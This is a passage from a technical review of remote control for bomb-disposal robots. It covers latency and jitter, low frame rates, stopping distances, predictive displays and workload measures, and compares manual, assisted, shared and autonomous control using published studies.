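Timing each direction separately helps to locate a problem, but the clocks at both ends must agree. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that steers wires through blood vessels. They avoided having to synchronise clocks by running both ends on one computer, with a simulated network in between. Their timings excluded the camera, the video coding and decoding, the display and the motors. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but a sales figure measured the same way would understate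 the robot's total delay. Buyers comparing latency figures therefore need to know where each measurement started and stopped.

The test should take place where the robot will work, with all the cameras running, and the tester should record the slowest readings as well as the average. For example, if 95 readings were 0.21 seconds and five were 2 seconds, the average would be about 0.3 seconds, but an operator who pressed stop during one of the five would face a 2-second delay.

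### Why a steady delay is easier to handle

Engineers call variation in delay "jitter". An operator can learn how early to let go of the stick if the delay is constant. When it varies, the same early release stops the robot short one time and too far forward the next. An operator who sees no response may also push again, and the robot then carries out both commands. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that over-steering and repeated commands are common when delay is unpredictable.

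The same review repeats a suggestion that a short variable delay could be worse than a longer fixed one. It comes from *Effects of Time Delay on Telerobotic Control of Neutral Buoyancy Vehicles* (Lane, Carignan and colleagues, 2002), a University of Maryland paper on underwater robots. Operators in Maryland and Texas steered a camera vehicle in an Alabama water tank by satellite, usually with a delay of about 250 ms. From Maryland, 97% of delays were under 300 ms, but every few minutes one lasted between 1.5 and 6 seconds. From Texas, the delay varied more but long delays were less frequent. The constant variation worried the operators more than the rare long delays, and they wanted to eliminate it even if the average delay rose. Lane and colleagues did not measure whether this would have improved the operators' performance.

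Other results are mixed. *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) reports that, with a very large robot arm, a fixed delay of 150 ms caused bigger errors and longer task times than a delay varying randomly between 0 and 150 ms. But the varying delay averaged only about 75 ms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variation. When Chen and colleagues increased the jitter around a fixed average delay in the blood-vessel study, completion time did not rise steadily. Variable delay can be worse than a longer fixed delay, but these experiments don't establish that it usually is.

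A designer can make delay steadier by holding early messages back. If commands take between 100 and 300 ms to arrive, the robot can wait until each is 300 ms old before acting on it. Driving becomes slower but more predictable. The stop command should skip this wait so that the robot acts on it as soon as it arrives.

Jitter is a particular problem for haptic feedback because the forces reach the operator's hand late, when the hand may already be moving the other way. The late force can then amplify the movement it should have resisted. Niemeyer (2016) warns in *Telerobotics* that variable delays and lost data can easily make force-feedback loops unstable. An operator with a haptic grip should be able to turn the forces off when the link is poor.

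### Low frame rates, jamming and cables

A weak link carries less data, so the robot may have to send fewer frames per second. Before compression, the data rate is the frame rate multiplied by the pixels per frame and the bits per pixel, so halving the frame rate saves as much data as halving the number of pixels. But at five frames per second, a robot travelling at 1 m/s moves 20 cm between frames.

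In experiments, the lowest usable frame rate was roughly five to eight frames per second. Massimino and Sheridan found in 1994 that remote handling suffered at five or six and became almost impossible below three, according to a review by Chen and colleagues for the Army. The review also cites a recommendation of at least eight for driving ground robots. In *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017), Mellinkoff, Bailey and colleagues had three people search for painted rocks with a small rover and recommended staying above five, though their main experiment compared only four, five and six.

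A low frame rate also adds latency, because the operator waits longer for the next picture. Spjut (2021) reports that, once researchers separate the two effects, reducing latency improves aiming more than raising the frame rate does. An overloaded robot should therefore discard old frames rather than queue them, which would keep the video smooth but delayed.

If the coder produces more data than the link can carry, the picture may freeze. In the blood-vessel study the coder had a target of 30 megabits per second, and when Chen and colleagues limited the link to 25, the video froze so badly that nobody could complete the task. A frozen picture is dangerous because it looks just like a live picture of a robot standing still. The control unit should show how old the picture is, and the coder should send less data as the link weakens.

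Distance, walls and jamming can weaken the link. Jamming may come from an attacker or from the team's own equipment for blocking radio-controlled triggers. A weak link makes the radio resend more messages, so the operator may notice rising latency and a stuttering picture before losing contact. Latency measured with the team's jammers switched off may be far lower than in a real operation.

Switching to a fibre-optic cable does not speed up the camera, coder, display or motors. Cable control also doesn't guarantee better driving. Sanders (2009), in *Analysis of the effects of time delays on the teleoperation*, compared a robot on a cable with another on a radio link and found that operators tended to do better with the radio. The robots were different systems, though, so the cable may not have been the cause.

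### What delay does to an operator

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people doing a simple remote handling task. They found that, under certain circumstances, they could use measurements made without delay to predict how long the task would take with it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explains why. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement, stopped until the picture caught up and then decided on the next one. A task that needs five such movements therefore includes five extra waits.

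Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the work with an arm that copied the full movement of the operator's hand. Three people stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted a plate over a peg with a delay of 3.5 seconds. Completion time again depended on the number of waits, and the delay most affected the final, precise positioning, which in bomb disposal is the last few centimetres before the gripper reaches the bag.

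Much shorter delays also matter. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, asked eight people to point at targets on a screen with a mouse. When the delay rose from 8.3 to 225 ms, the average movement time rose from 0.91 to 1.49 seconds and the error rate from 3.6% to 11.3%. A delay of 75 ms already had a measurable effect.

They also found that delay does more harm when the target is small or far away. They measured difficulty in bits, as log₂(distance ÷ width + 1), and fitted this equation to their results, with times in milliseconds:

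movement time = 230 + (169 + delay) × difficulty

A handle 2 cm wide and 30 cm away has a difficulty of log₂(16) = 4 bits, so a delay of 200 ms adds 800 ms to the movement. A zip pull 5 mm wide at the same distance has a difficulty of about 6 bits, so the same delay adds about 1,200 ms. One explanation is that people point by making several small corrections and have to wait for the picture before each one. The equation accounted for 93.5% of the variation in movement time, compared with 89.8% for a simpler one in which delay adds the same amount to every movement. The times were measured with a mouse and would be different for a robot arm, but the arm's operator also has to make corrections.

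Lane and colleagues tested longer delays on two tasks. In the first, two experts flew the underwater vehicle through hoops with delays of up to 3 seconds. They did not slow significantly with delays of up to 1 second, but reported using move-and-wait with longer ones. In the second, five trained people guided a simulated robot arm to put a bolt tool into a hole. They were significantly slower at 0.5 seconds and slowed further with each increase. At 3 seconds, flying through the hoops took 132% longer than without delay, and inserting the tool took 213% longer.

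Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, measured operators' brain activity as well as their driving performance. Ten volunteers with an average age of 23 drove a simulated robot along a route while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers delayed the joystick commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. Speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms, but the EEG changed between 100 and 200 ms, in ways that other researchers have linked to higher mental workload. The operators may therefore have been working harder even at delays too short to significantly worsen their driving.

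The researchers found no significant change in speed or in the EEG between 400 and 500 ms. They concluded that the brain had reached its limit, and suggested 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay. That goes too far, because failing to find a difference among ten people does not show that there isn't one. They also describe their evidence as the first of its kind, but there was an earlier study by Ye, Zhou and Zhu (2023), *Brain Functional Connectivity under Teleoperation Latency*. It scanned the brains of 41 people controlling a simulated robot arm and found that delay increased functional connectivity between areas involved in planning and movement. Neither study tested EOD operators.

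### Why the thresholds disagree

Depending on the experiment, delay starts to matter at 75 ms, 200 ms, half a second or a full second. These thresholds differ partly because researchers put the delay in different places. The EEG experiment delayed only the commands. In the blood-vessel study, the worst combined condition had a nominal delay of 250 ms in each direction, so the operator waited at least 500 ms to see a result. A delay reported as "250 ms" in two papers may therefore be twice as long in one as in the other.

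The thresholds also depend on which delays the researchers tested. The Army review reports that Lane's operators took longer over positioning when the delay exceeded 500 ms, but that experiment tested no delays between zero and 500 ms, so the slowing could have begun at a much shorter delay. The number of participants also affects the thresholds. A larger EEG experiment might have found significant slowing below 200 ms.

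The effect of delay also depends on the machine and the task. Lane's underwater vehicle kept drifting when the operator let go of the controls, so the operator could not stop and wait, as the operator of a tracked robot on level ground can. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a simulated vehicle stayed in its lane reliably until the video delay reached 150 to 225 ms, and then failed abruptly. An automatic controller was steering, whereas a person might have slowed down.

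In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, participants guiding a robot arm along a path began pausing between movements, so the researchers imposed a pace and a time limit to stop them. The results therefore apply to continuous control. An EOD operator can usually pause, although each pause prolongs the job.

Operators also differ in how well they handle delay. NC State's *Sensitivity to Time Improves Performance at Remotely Controlling Devices* describes an experiment in which 22 people drove a remote-controlled car with delays of 400 ms to 1 second. Those who were better at judging short periods of time made 3.5 errors a minute, compared with 6.1 for the others. They were no faster, but they paused 0.2 seconds longer between commands. Making a robot move less than the operator's hand helps under delay, but Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025),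 working with a surgical robot, found in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* that the best scale differed from one person to another. An EOD control unit should therefore let each operator adjust the scale.

Finally, a threshold depends on what counts as failure. When the simulated network in the blood-vessel study lost 5% of its data packets, operators still succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, but all eight clinicians rated the link unacceptable. For an EOD robot, it is sensible to repeat the intended task at several delays and record both time and unwanted contacts, rather than use a limit from another machine.

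Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, argue that networks are no longer the main obstacle in most remote work. They compare published requirements, such as a delay under 200 ms for remote surgery and under 50 ms for precise industrial handling, with what 5G can deliver, and conclude that 5G is good enough in favourable conditions. The operator's skill, the interface and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening at the robot, understanding it and predicting what comes next) then limit performance more than the network does. In their trial, five people guided a loop along a bent wire with less than 20 ms of delay. Performance still varied strongly with experience, and force feedback helped experienced operators but gave novices more to think about.

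The trial was qualitative and did not measure workload. The broader argument is convincing for a robot on a good cable or with a clear line of sight, where money may be better spent on training and camera views than on a faster radio. It is much less convincing for a robot inside a concrete station with a jammer running.

Varga and Haidegger also give the fastest human visual reaction time as about 40 ms, which looks like a mistake, since Mellinkoff and colleagues give about 200 ms. Either way, reaction time is a poor guide to how much latency is harmless. Mellinkoff and colleagues infer from it that people cannot distinguish delays of up to about half a second from live control, but the mouse users were measurably slower with a delay of 75 ms.

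### How far the robot travels before it stops

Latency matters most when the operator has to stop the robot. The distance it covers after an obstacle becomes visible to its camera is:

d = v(latency + reaction time) + v²/2a

Here v is the robot's speed and a is its deceleration when braking. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. The full round-trip latency counts because the robot keeps moving while the picture travels to the operator and while the command travels back.

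Suppose the robot travels at 1 m/s, the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react and the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second (the numbers in this example and later ones in this section are illustrative). With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the robot stops in 1 × (0.5 + 0.7) + 1²/(2 × 2) = 1.45 m. With a latency of 2 seconds, it needs 2.95 m to stop. Better brakes would hardly help, because braking accounts for only 0.25 m of each distance.

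An onboard sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds can stop the same robot in 0.35 m, regardless of delay in the link. This is a strong reason to let the robot stop itself. However, the sensor has to recognise the obstacle, and it may also stop the robot for things that don't matter, such as the blades of grass in the Idaho trials. Sanders found that operators may drive better without help from sensors when the surroundings are simple and the delay is short, but benefit from it when the surroundings are complicated or the delay is long.

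The formula can also be used to set a speed limit. With only 1.5 m of ground known to be clear, the robot can travel at about 1.03 m/s if the latency is 0.5 seconds, but only 0.53 m/s if it is 2 seconds. Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011), in *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, built ground-robot software that limited the speeds an operator could command according to the latency, smoothed the joystick inputs, and made an emergency stop if the commands and video got out of sync.

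Any speed limit for driving under a veto should also allow for the video delay. In the earlier example, an operator who recognised an obstacle 3 m away needed 3.5 seconds to stop the robot, which limited it to 0.86 m/s. That calculation allowed for the command's delay but not the video's. If the video arrives 0.5 seconds late, the total time rises to 4 seconds and the limit falls to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 m/s.

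### One approved plan or twelve corrections

Guiding a robot step by step is slow when the link has a long delay. When Mellinkoff and colleagues raised their rover's latency from at most 0.4 seconds to 2.6 seconds, two operators took 150% longer to find their targets. Operators can avoid most of the waits by approving a whole movement in advance.

Suppose an operator needs 12 corrections to bring a gripper to a bag. Each correction takes 1.5 seconds, followed by a wait equal to the latency plus 0.5 seconds to react. The total is 12 × (1.5 + latency + 0.5), or 24 + 12 × latency, in seconds. With assisted planning, the operator spends 20 seconds specifying and approving a path, the arm takes 18 seconds to follow it, and the operator waits for the latency plus 0.5 seconds only once, at the end, for a total of 38.5 + latency.

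| Latency | Twelve corrections | One approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 36 s | 39.5 s |
| 2 s | 48 s | 40.5 s |
| 3 s | 60 s | 41.5 s |

The two methods take the same time when 24 + 12 × latency = 38.5 + latency, which gives a latency of about 1.3 seconds. Each additional second of latency adds 12 seconds to the manual method and one second to the plan. The comparison doesn't work for very short delays, because operators then steer continuously instead of stopping to wait.

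The break-even latency depends heavily on how good the plan is. If the first plan fails and the operator has to repeat the process, the planning time doubles and the break-even latency rises to 5.3 seconds. It is also 5.3 seconds for an easy reach that needs only six corrections. Times from EOD technicians using assisted planning are better evidence than this arithmetic, but the arithmetic shows which quantities to measure.

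Approving a longer movement also means trusting it for longer. Once the arm is moving, the operator is on the loop, and the stop command has to cross the same slow link. At 5 cm/s, with a 0.7-second reaction time, the arm travels 6 cm before it begins to stop with a latency of 0.5 seconds, and 13.5 cm with a latency of 2 seconds. A button that the operator holds down during the movement does not remove this delay, because the operator still relies on delayed video to decide when to let go.

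Delay also shortens the time the operator has to veto an action. With a 5-second countdown, a latency of 2 seconds leaves the operator only 3 seconds to decide. The robot should lengthen the countdown as latency rises. If the link fails completely, the robot has to rely on its lost-link behaviour.

An approved movement should therefore still stop 10 cm above the bag, where the operator takes over, even when the link is delayed. Stopping there adds one wait, which is 2.5 seconds at a latency of 2 seconds, plus the time the operator spends checking. The arm should also have its own means of stopping, such as a limit on gripper force, because a sensor on the robot can react before the operator sees the contact.

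### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator where the robot should be now, rather than where it was when the camera captured the picture. The computer applies the operator's commands to a model of the robot and draws the result over the delayed video, often as a transparent "ghost". If the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and the latency is 1 second, the ghost appears half a metre ahead of the robot in the picture. The operator can steer the ghost continuously while the real robot catches up.

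In a review for the Army, Chen and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Ricks, Nielsen and Goodrich in which people using a predictive display finished navigation tasks 17% faster, with a fifth as many collisions. But the display also showed distances to obstacles and a view from behind the robot, so prediction may not account for all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues also write that predictive displays can reduce task time by "50% to 150%". The upper figure is impossible, because task time cannot fall by more than 100%.

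The ghost can only be as accurate as the model that generates it. Hall (2004), in *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques*, tested a display that showed a vehicle's commanded position and found that people were slower and less accurate with it when there was no delay. Differences between the commanded and actual positions may have confused them. A control unit should therefore make the ghost look clearly different from the robot and let the operator hide it when latency is low.

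Prediction is also much more accurate for free movement than for contact. The model can calculate where the gripper should be, but it does not account for a track slipping on a wet floor or the bag's strap catching on a seat. Before closing the gripper, the operator should wait until the video shows the real arm in position.

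## Comparing speed, errors and workload

Researchers can estimate when assisted planning should be better than manual control, but only a trial can show whether it is. In a fair trial, the same people do the same task with each control scheme, and the order varies so that practice does not favour the scheme used last. Researchers also need to measure speed, errors and workload, because a quick scheme may cause more mistakes and an accurate one may exhaust the operator.

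### What to measure

Completion time should run from when the operator takes control until the task is done. For assisted planning, that includes time spent studying previews. Timing only the arm's movement would make any scheme that requires operator approval look faster than it is.

Failed attempts need a separate count because completion times alone can make a control method that usually fails look merely slow. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten novices use a two-armed robot to drill into concrete, place a bracket and fasten screws. The researchers averaged the times over successful attempts only. With fully manual control through a virtual-reality headset, placing the bracket took an average of 198.6 seconds, but only 4 of 100 attempts succeeded.

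For a bomb-disposal robot, the most important errors are unwanted contacts. A tester should count contacts with the device separately from contacts with a table or a seat, and should also record each time the robot accidentally shifts the device, for example by dragging it during a lift. Repeated grasps also matter, because when the gripper misses and the operator has to try again, the task takes longer and the gripper has to approach the bag again.

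NASA-TLX measures workload by asking the operator, after the task, to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, often from 0 to 100. A high score for performance means that the operator thinks it went badly. The simplest version, Raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings. In the weighted version, the operator also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it:

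weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Comparing a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another makes little sense, because the same ratings can produce different scores. For example, if an operator rates mental demand at 80 and the other five scales at 30, the raw score is (80 + 5 × 30) ÷ 6 = 38. If the operator also picks mental demand in all five pairs that include it, the weighted score is (5 × 80 + 10 × 30) ÷ 15 = 47.

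A secondary task measures how much attention an operator has to spare while controlling the robot. The tester compares how well the operator does this task while controlling the robot with how well they do it on its own. The tester has to tell the operator which task takes priority. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, found in pilot tests that people told to do their best at both either ignored the second task or gave random answers. For a bomb-disposal team, a realistic second task would be answering the team leader's questions over the radio.

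### What NASA-TLX misses

Operators fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so it gives one score for the whole task. Nine calm minutes and ten seconds of panic may produce the same score as ten moderately busy minutes, though the panic is what a designer most needs to know about. Averaging can also hide brief changes in physical measurements. *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, a 2008 US Army study by Chen, Drexler and colleagues, estimated arousal from the intervals between operators' heartbeats. It found no significant differences between conditions, even where NASA-TLX showed clear ones, and suggested that averaging over each mission had hidden the changes. Testers can reduce the problem by asking for ratings after each phase of the job, such as the approach, the search and the grasp.

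NASA-TLX also measures how hard the work felt, which may not be the same as how much attention it took. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people aged 18 to 32 guide a robot arm along a path while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. The computer knew the correct path and blended its own command with the operator's:

command = γ × computer's position + (1 − γ) × operator's position

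If γ is 0.8, an operator whose hand strays 10 cm from the path pulls the arm only 2 cm off it. The researchers compared low values of γ (0 and 0.2) with high ones (0.6 and 0.8). NASA-TLX scores changed significantly with the level of autonomy, but tapping errors and a measure of mental effort based on pupil size did not.

People may judge how hard they worked partly by how well the task went, and the blending had a large effect on how accurately the arm followed the path. Or the tapping may have been too easy, in trials of only ten seconds, to show a real difference in attention. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a lower NASA-TLX score does not prove that the operator has attention to spare for the team leader or an unexpected wire.

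Nor is a low score always good news. An operator who has stopped watching the robot will probably report very little workload.

### Approving an arm's movements

The best evidence on assisted planning for EOD comes from *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020). Its 12 participants all had practical experience of remote robots. Six had an EOD background, including three working EOD technicians. The other six had operated MIT's robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research competition in which robots did disaster-response tasks such as opening doors and turning valves.

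The participants controlled a robot with two arms, each with seven joints and a three-fingered hand. They sat in a separate room and couldn't see it directly. Each of them used four interfaces:

- **Hand control with cameras.** The operator moved a small replica of the robot's arms, and the robot copied the movement at once. Four cameras showed the robot's surroundings.
- **Hand control with a 3D view.** This added a live three-dimensional picture from a laser scanner.
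- **On-screen positioning.** The operator dragged virtual hands to where the robot's hands should go. Software planned the movement and played an animation of it, and the robot moved once the operator approved.
- **Assisted planning.** The operator clicked a button and the software suggested the next movement in the task. The operator watched the animation and approved it, or rejected it and positioned the hands on screen instead.

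The first task was to pick up a cylinder and drop it into a container. The second was to steady a box with one hand while pulling a cylinder out of it with the other. The third was to open a cabinet by a rope handle, reach inside and press a button. Each of the 12 participants completed each task twice with each of the four interfaces, for a total of 288 runs. Participants spent two days on the study and practised with each interface for as long as they needed.

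On-screen positioning was significantly slower than every other interface, on all three tasks and for both groups. The operator gets a preview to approve, but must first specify the position and orientation of each hand by mouse, which is slow. This delay makes on-screen positioning less attractive as a compromise between manual control and autonomy.

Assisted planning took about as long as hand control. On all three tasks, its average time was a little longer than hand control with cameras, and on two of them it was shorter than hand control with the 3D view, but none of these differences was significant. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the approvals seem to have added little time, which is a good result for a scheme that makes the operator stop and check every movement.

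The robot also made fewer mistakes with assisted planning. It hit the target object significantly less often than with any other interface, and accidentally moved it significantly less often than with either kind of hand control. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues give different p-values for the collisions in the paper and in its supplement, apparently because the paper prints the values for collisions with other objects. Both sets are below 0.05. Assisted planning needed significantly fewer repeated grasps than on-screen positioning, but the researchers report no significant advantage over hand control.

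In both groups, overall NASA-TLX scores and ratings for mental demand, physical demand and effort were significantly lower with assisted planning than with each of the other interfaces. The differences in frustration were less consistent, and the operators did not rate their own performance significantly better with assisted planning than with hand control.

Operators said the 3D view was very informative, but it slowed manual control without significantly reducing errors. The researchers think this was because operators had to adjust the view while their hands were busy with the controller. An EOD team considering a 3D display should therefore check who will adjust the view and which hand they will use.

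### How far the MIT result carries over to EOD

The EOD group were significantly slower than the roboticists at on-screen positioning, apparently taking about 1.7 times as long. With assisted planning, the groups' times did not differ significantly, so Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues called it a "performance equalizer". It may have equalised speed, but their supplement shows that, across the four interfaces combined, the EOD group accidentally moved the target object more often and repeated more grasps. The roboticists already knew the on-screen software from the competition, so familiarity probably explains some of the difference.

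A more serious limitation is that the software had learned each task beforehand from a human demonstration, as a series of steps with rules about where the hands should be in relation to the objects. It could adapt to an object in a new position, but in this study each object always started in the same place. A technician opening an unfamiliar bag may have no suitable demonstration to use.

When a suggestion is bad, the operator has to use on-screen positioning, the slowest interface in the study. Suppose, for illustration, that a movement takes 30 seconds by hand control or with a good suggestion and 60 seconds by on-screen positioning, and that rejecting a bad suggestion takes 10 seconds. If the operator rejects one suggestion in four, the average time is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 seconds. With hand control as the fallback, the average is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 32.5 seconds. An EOD robot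 with assisted planning should therefore probably keep a good manual controller as well.

Every interface in the MIT study kept the human in the loop. With hand control the operator commanded each movement, and with the other two the robot waited for approval. None relied on a veto, so the study is good evidence for choosing between ways of commanding and approving, but it provides no direct evidence on whether a veto would be faster, safer or less tiring.

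### Which parts of the job to hand over

In the MIT study, the software planned whole movements. In their construction study, Chen and colleagues divided a single drilling job into parts and handed them to the robot one by one. The ten novices made 100 attempts at each human-operated level, and the robot made another 100 alone.

| What the human controlled | Success | Average tilt of the hole | Average time |
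|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 1.8° | 15.0 s |
| Choosing the target | 92% | 2.5° | 18.3 s |
| The above and the approach | 88% | 3.0° | 21.7 s |
| The above and the fine alignment | 72% | 12.2° | 32.4 s |
| The above and the drilling | 58% | 14.5° | 58.5 s |
| Everything, including withdrawing the drill | 53% | 15.0° | 92.5 s |

Success fell most when the novices took over the fine alignment, and little by comparison when they chose the target and brought the drill near it. The researchers always added the steps in the same order, so the table can't isolate the effect of each one, but it suggests that a robot's help is most valuable in fine alignment. An EOD technician would surely align a tool better than a novice, so the drop might be smaller on a real team.

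A robot working alone looks like the best choice in this table, but in a separate comparison it succeeded less often than a shared mode when half or more of the relevant view was blocked. In the shared mode, the human chose the target, made the approach and withdrew the drill, and could correct the robot or make it try again. In normal conditions, the automatic mode succeeded in 96% of attempts and the shared mode in 82%. With a quarter of the view blocked, the rates were 91% and 81%. With half blocked, the automatic mode fell to 56%, against 77% for the shared mode, and with three-quarters blocked it fell to 33%, against 73%. The inside of a train carriage, with seats, luggage and poor light, seems closer to the last two conditions than to the first.

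Shared control also reduced the average Raw TLX score for drilling from 61.7 to 32.9, a fall of 47%, and all six scales contributed. But the novices were comparing it with a manual interface that failed in almost half of their drilling attempts, whereas the operators in the MIT study were experts with a manual controller that worked well. How much autonomy reduces workload depends heavily on how bad the manual alternative is, so designers should be suspicious of a big improvement over a poor controller.

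The construction researchers measured workload only for drilling and reported no significance tests. They also defined success generously, counting any drilling attempt that left a measurable hole without jamming, stopping for safety or running out of time. A bomb-disposal robot could meet an equivalent standard and still knock the bomb.

### Driving with a choice of modes

Driving can continue for minutes without a decision, so the robot has more chance to relieve the operator. In the Birmingham experiment, Chiou and colleagues had 24 people drive a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 m by 13.5 m maze and back, and 23 of them produced usable data. Most had experience of driving, video games or mobile robots, and all had to pass a training course first.

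Each participant made the journey in three modes. In teleoperation, they steered with a joystick. In autonomous mode, they clicked a destination on a map, and the robot planned a route and drove there. In the third mode, they could press a button at any time to switch between the two.

In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made it worse at finding its way. In another, they distracted the participant with ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical. Participants had to give the cards priority over driving. The researchers meant the cards to simulate interruptions such as an EOD operator having to report to the team commander. Each disruption occurred once on the way out and once on the way back.

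| Average per run | Teleoperation | Autonomy | Free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time for a set of ten cards | 41.7 s | 39.5 s | 39.3 s |
| Errors in a set of ten cards | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| NASA-TLX | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Free switching was significantly faster than teleoperation, but by less than 4%. It reduced collisions by much more. Recordings showed that most collisions under teleoperation happened when people tried to steer and answer the question cards at the same time. With free switching, an operator could let the robot drive, answer the questions, and take the joystick back when the scanner became unreliable.

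Free switching was also more work than autonomy. The NASA-TLX scores for all three modes differed significantly, with free switching in the middle. Participants described it as more stressful and demanding than autonomy but more fun, and many preferred it. The researchers suggest that deciding when to switch itself takes mental effort.

The card task did not confirm the differences in workload. Participants took 33.2 seconds to complete a set of cards when they had no robot to control and significantly longer in every driving mode, but the modes did not differ significantly from one another. Even when the robot was driving itself, participants took about six seconds longer. Either they were still watching the robot, or knowing that they would have to return to it distracted them.

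To rank the modes overall, the researchers added 10 seconds to the finishing time for each collision. Teleoperation scored better than autonomy on this measure, at 453.9 seconds to 490, but the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. Autonomy was 54.3 seconds slower and had 1.82 fewer collisions, so it would rank first if the penalty were more than about 30 seconds per collision (54.3 ÷ 1.82). A 10-second penalty might be reasonable for bumping a wall on an empty platform, but no time penalty is large enough for hitting the device, so an EOD tester should report time and collisions separately.

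The maze design also favoured free switching. The noise and the cards never occurred together, so either the human or the robot was always fit to drive. On a real call-out, the team leader may ask the operator a question just as the robot starts to drive badly. The participants also had a complete map and had practised with both kinds of trouble, while a team entering an unfamiliar building would have neither advantage.

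Participants varied greatly in how often they switched. In the thesis *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, which includes the same experiment, Chiou (2017) reports that one participant switched 37 times in a single run. This participant kept taking over briefly at places such as sharp corners, where he felt the robot was driving badly. In a later simulated experiment, Chiou also let the robot initiate switches. Participants found it easiest when the robot made the switches and hardest when they had to make them themselves. Driving performance was best when either the participant or the robot could switch. A drawback for EOD is that mode confusion is more likely when the robot can change its own mode.

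### Added tasks in an Army crewstation

The 2008 US Army study by Chen and colleagues examined operators for whom controlling the robot was only part of the job. In a simulated control station of a military vehicle, 64 students from a university and the US Military Academy sent a ground robot on reconnaissance missions of up to 20 minutes. The students drove the robot by joystick in two of the four missions, and in the other two it followed a planned route by itself and paused at checkpoints. Software helped them find targets in one mission of each kind.

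The students were in four equal groups. The first had only the robot to deal with. The second also had to watch four gauges and press a button when one moved out of range, the third also had to listen for their call sign on the radio, and the fourth had to do both extra tasks.

Students reported significantly more workload when they drove. Averaging the published scores for the four groups gives about 59 for teleoperation and 51 for the semi-autonomous robot. Students also had significantly better situation awareness with the semi-autonomous robot, which contradicts the common worry that people lose track of what is happening unless they drive. The researchers measured awareness by pausing the simulation and asking questions about the mission. They attributed the difference to steering, which they said took attention away from the surroundings.

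Neither kind of automation significantly changed the overall proportion of targets that students identified at the checkpoints. For threats along the route, students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better when driving by joystick, while those who rated themselves poor at it did better with the semi-autonomous robot. An EOD team therefore can't assume that one mode will suit all its technicians.

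The target-finding software also reduced workload. On the same simple averages, it lowered the score by about 6 points when the robot drove itself but by only about 2 when the student drove. Perhaps students who were busy steering had little attention left for the software's suggestions. If the same applied to EOD, automatic marking of suspicious objects would help most when the operator isn't steering.

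The students' task was very different from bomb disposal. They were looking for soldiers in a simulated town, and a wrong turn by the robot had no serious consequences. But the added tasks were realistic in one respect, because an EOD operator also has to listen to other people while working.

### When stepping in is the hard part

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result from Australia, where two experts supervised teams of three or four robots searching for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies representing survivors. The researchers began with records of four earlier cave missions, then ran 12 new missions of 30 minutes each. In six of these, the operator could redirect the robots or take over at any time. In the other six, the robots explored without direction, and the operator only checked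 the objects they reported.

Of these studies, this one is closest to human-on-the-loop control, because the robots kept going unless the operator stepped in. Both operators had worked on about 100 previous missions with the system.

The operators teleoperated the robots for an average of only 2 minutes and 3 seconds per mission. Robinson and colleagues give this as 7.6% of mission time in one passage and 1.25% in another, both small shares. Yet the operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could step in than when the robots explored alone.

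Driving was a small part of the operator's job. For 70% of the mission time, the robots were in a mode the researchers call directed autonomy, in which they drove themselves but followed the operator's instructions about where to go or which areas to search first. To give those instructions, the operator had to monitor several robots, judge whether each was making progress, and decide when to step in and whether a different plan would be better.

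Handling the robots' reports was almost like a secondary task, and the time operators took to do it followed a similar pattern. When they could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it for scoring, compared with 31 seconds. But they had not been told to be quick, and they had less to do in the hands-off missions because they weren't allowed to correct a report's wrong label or position.

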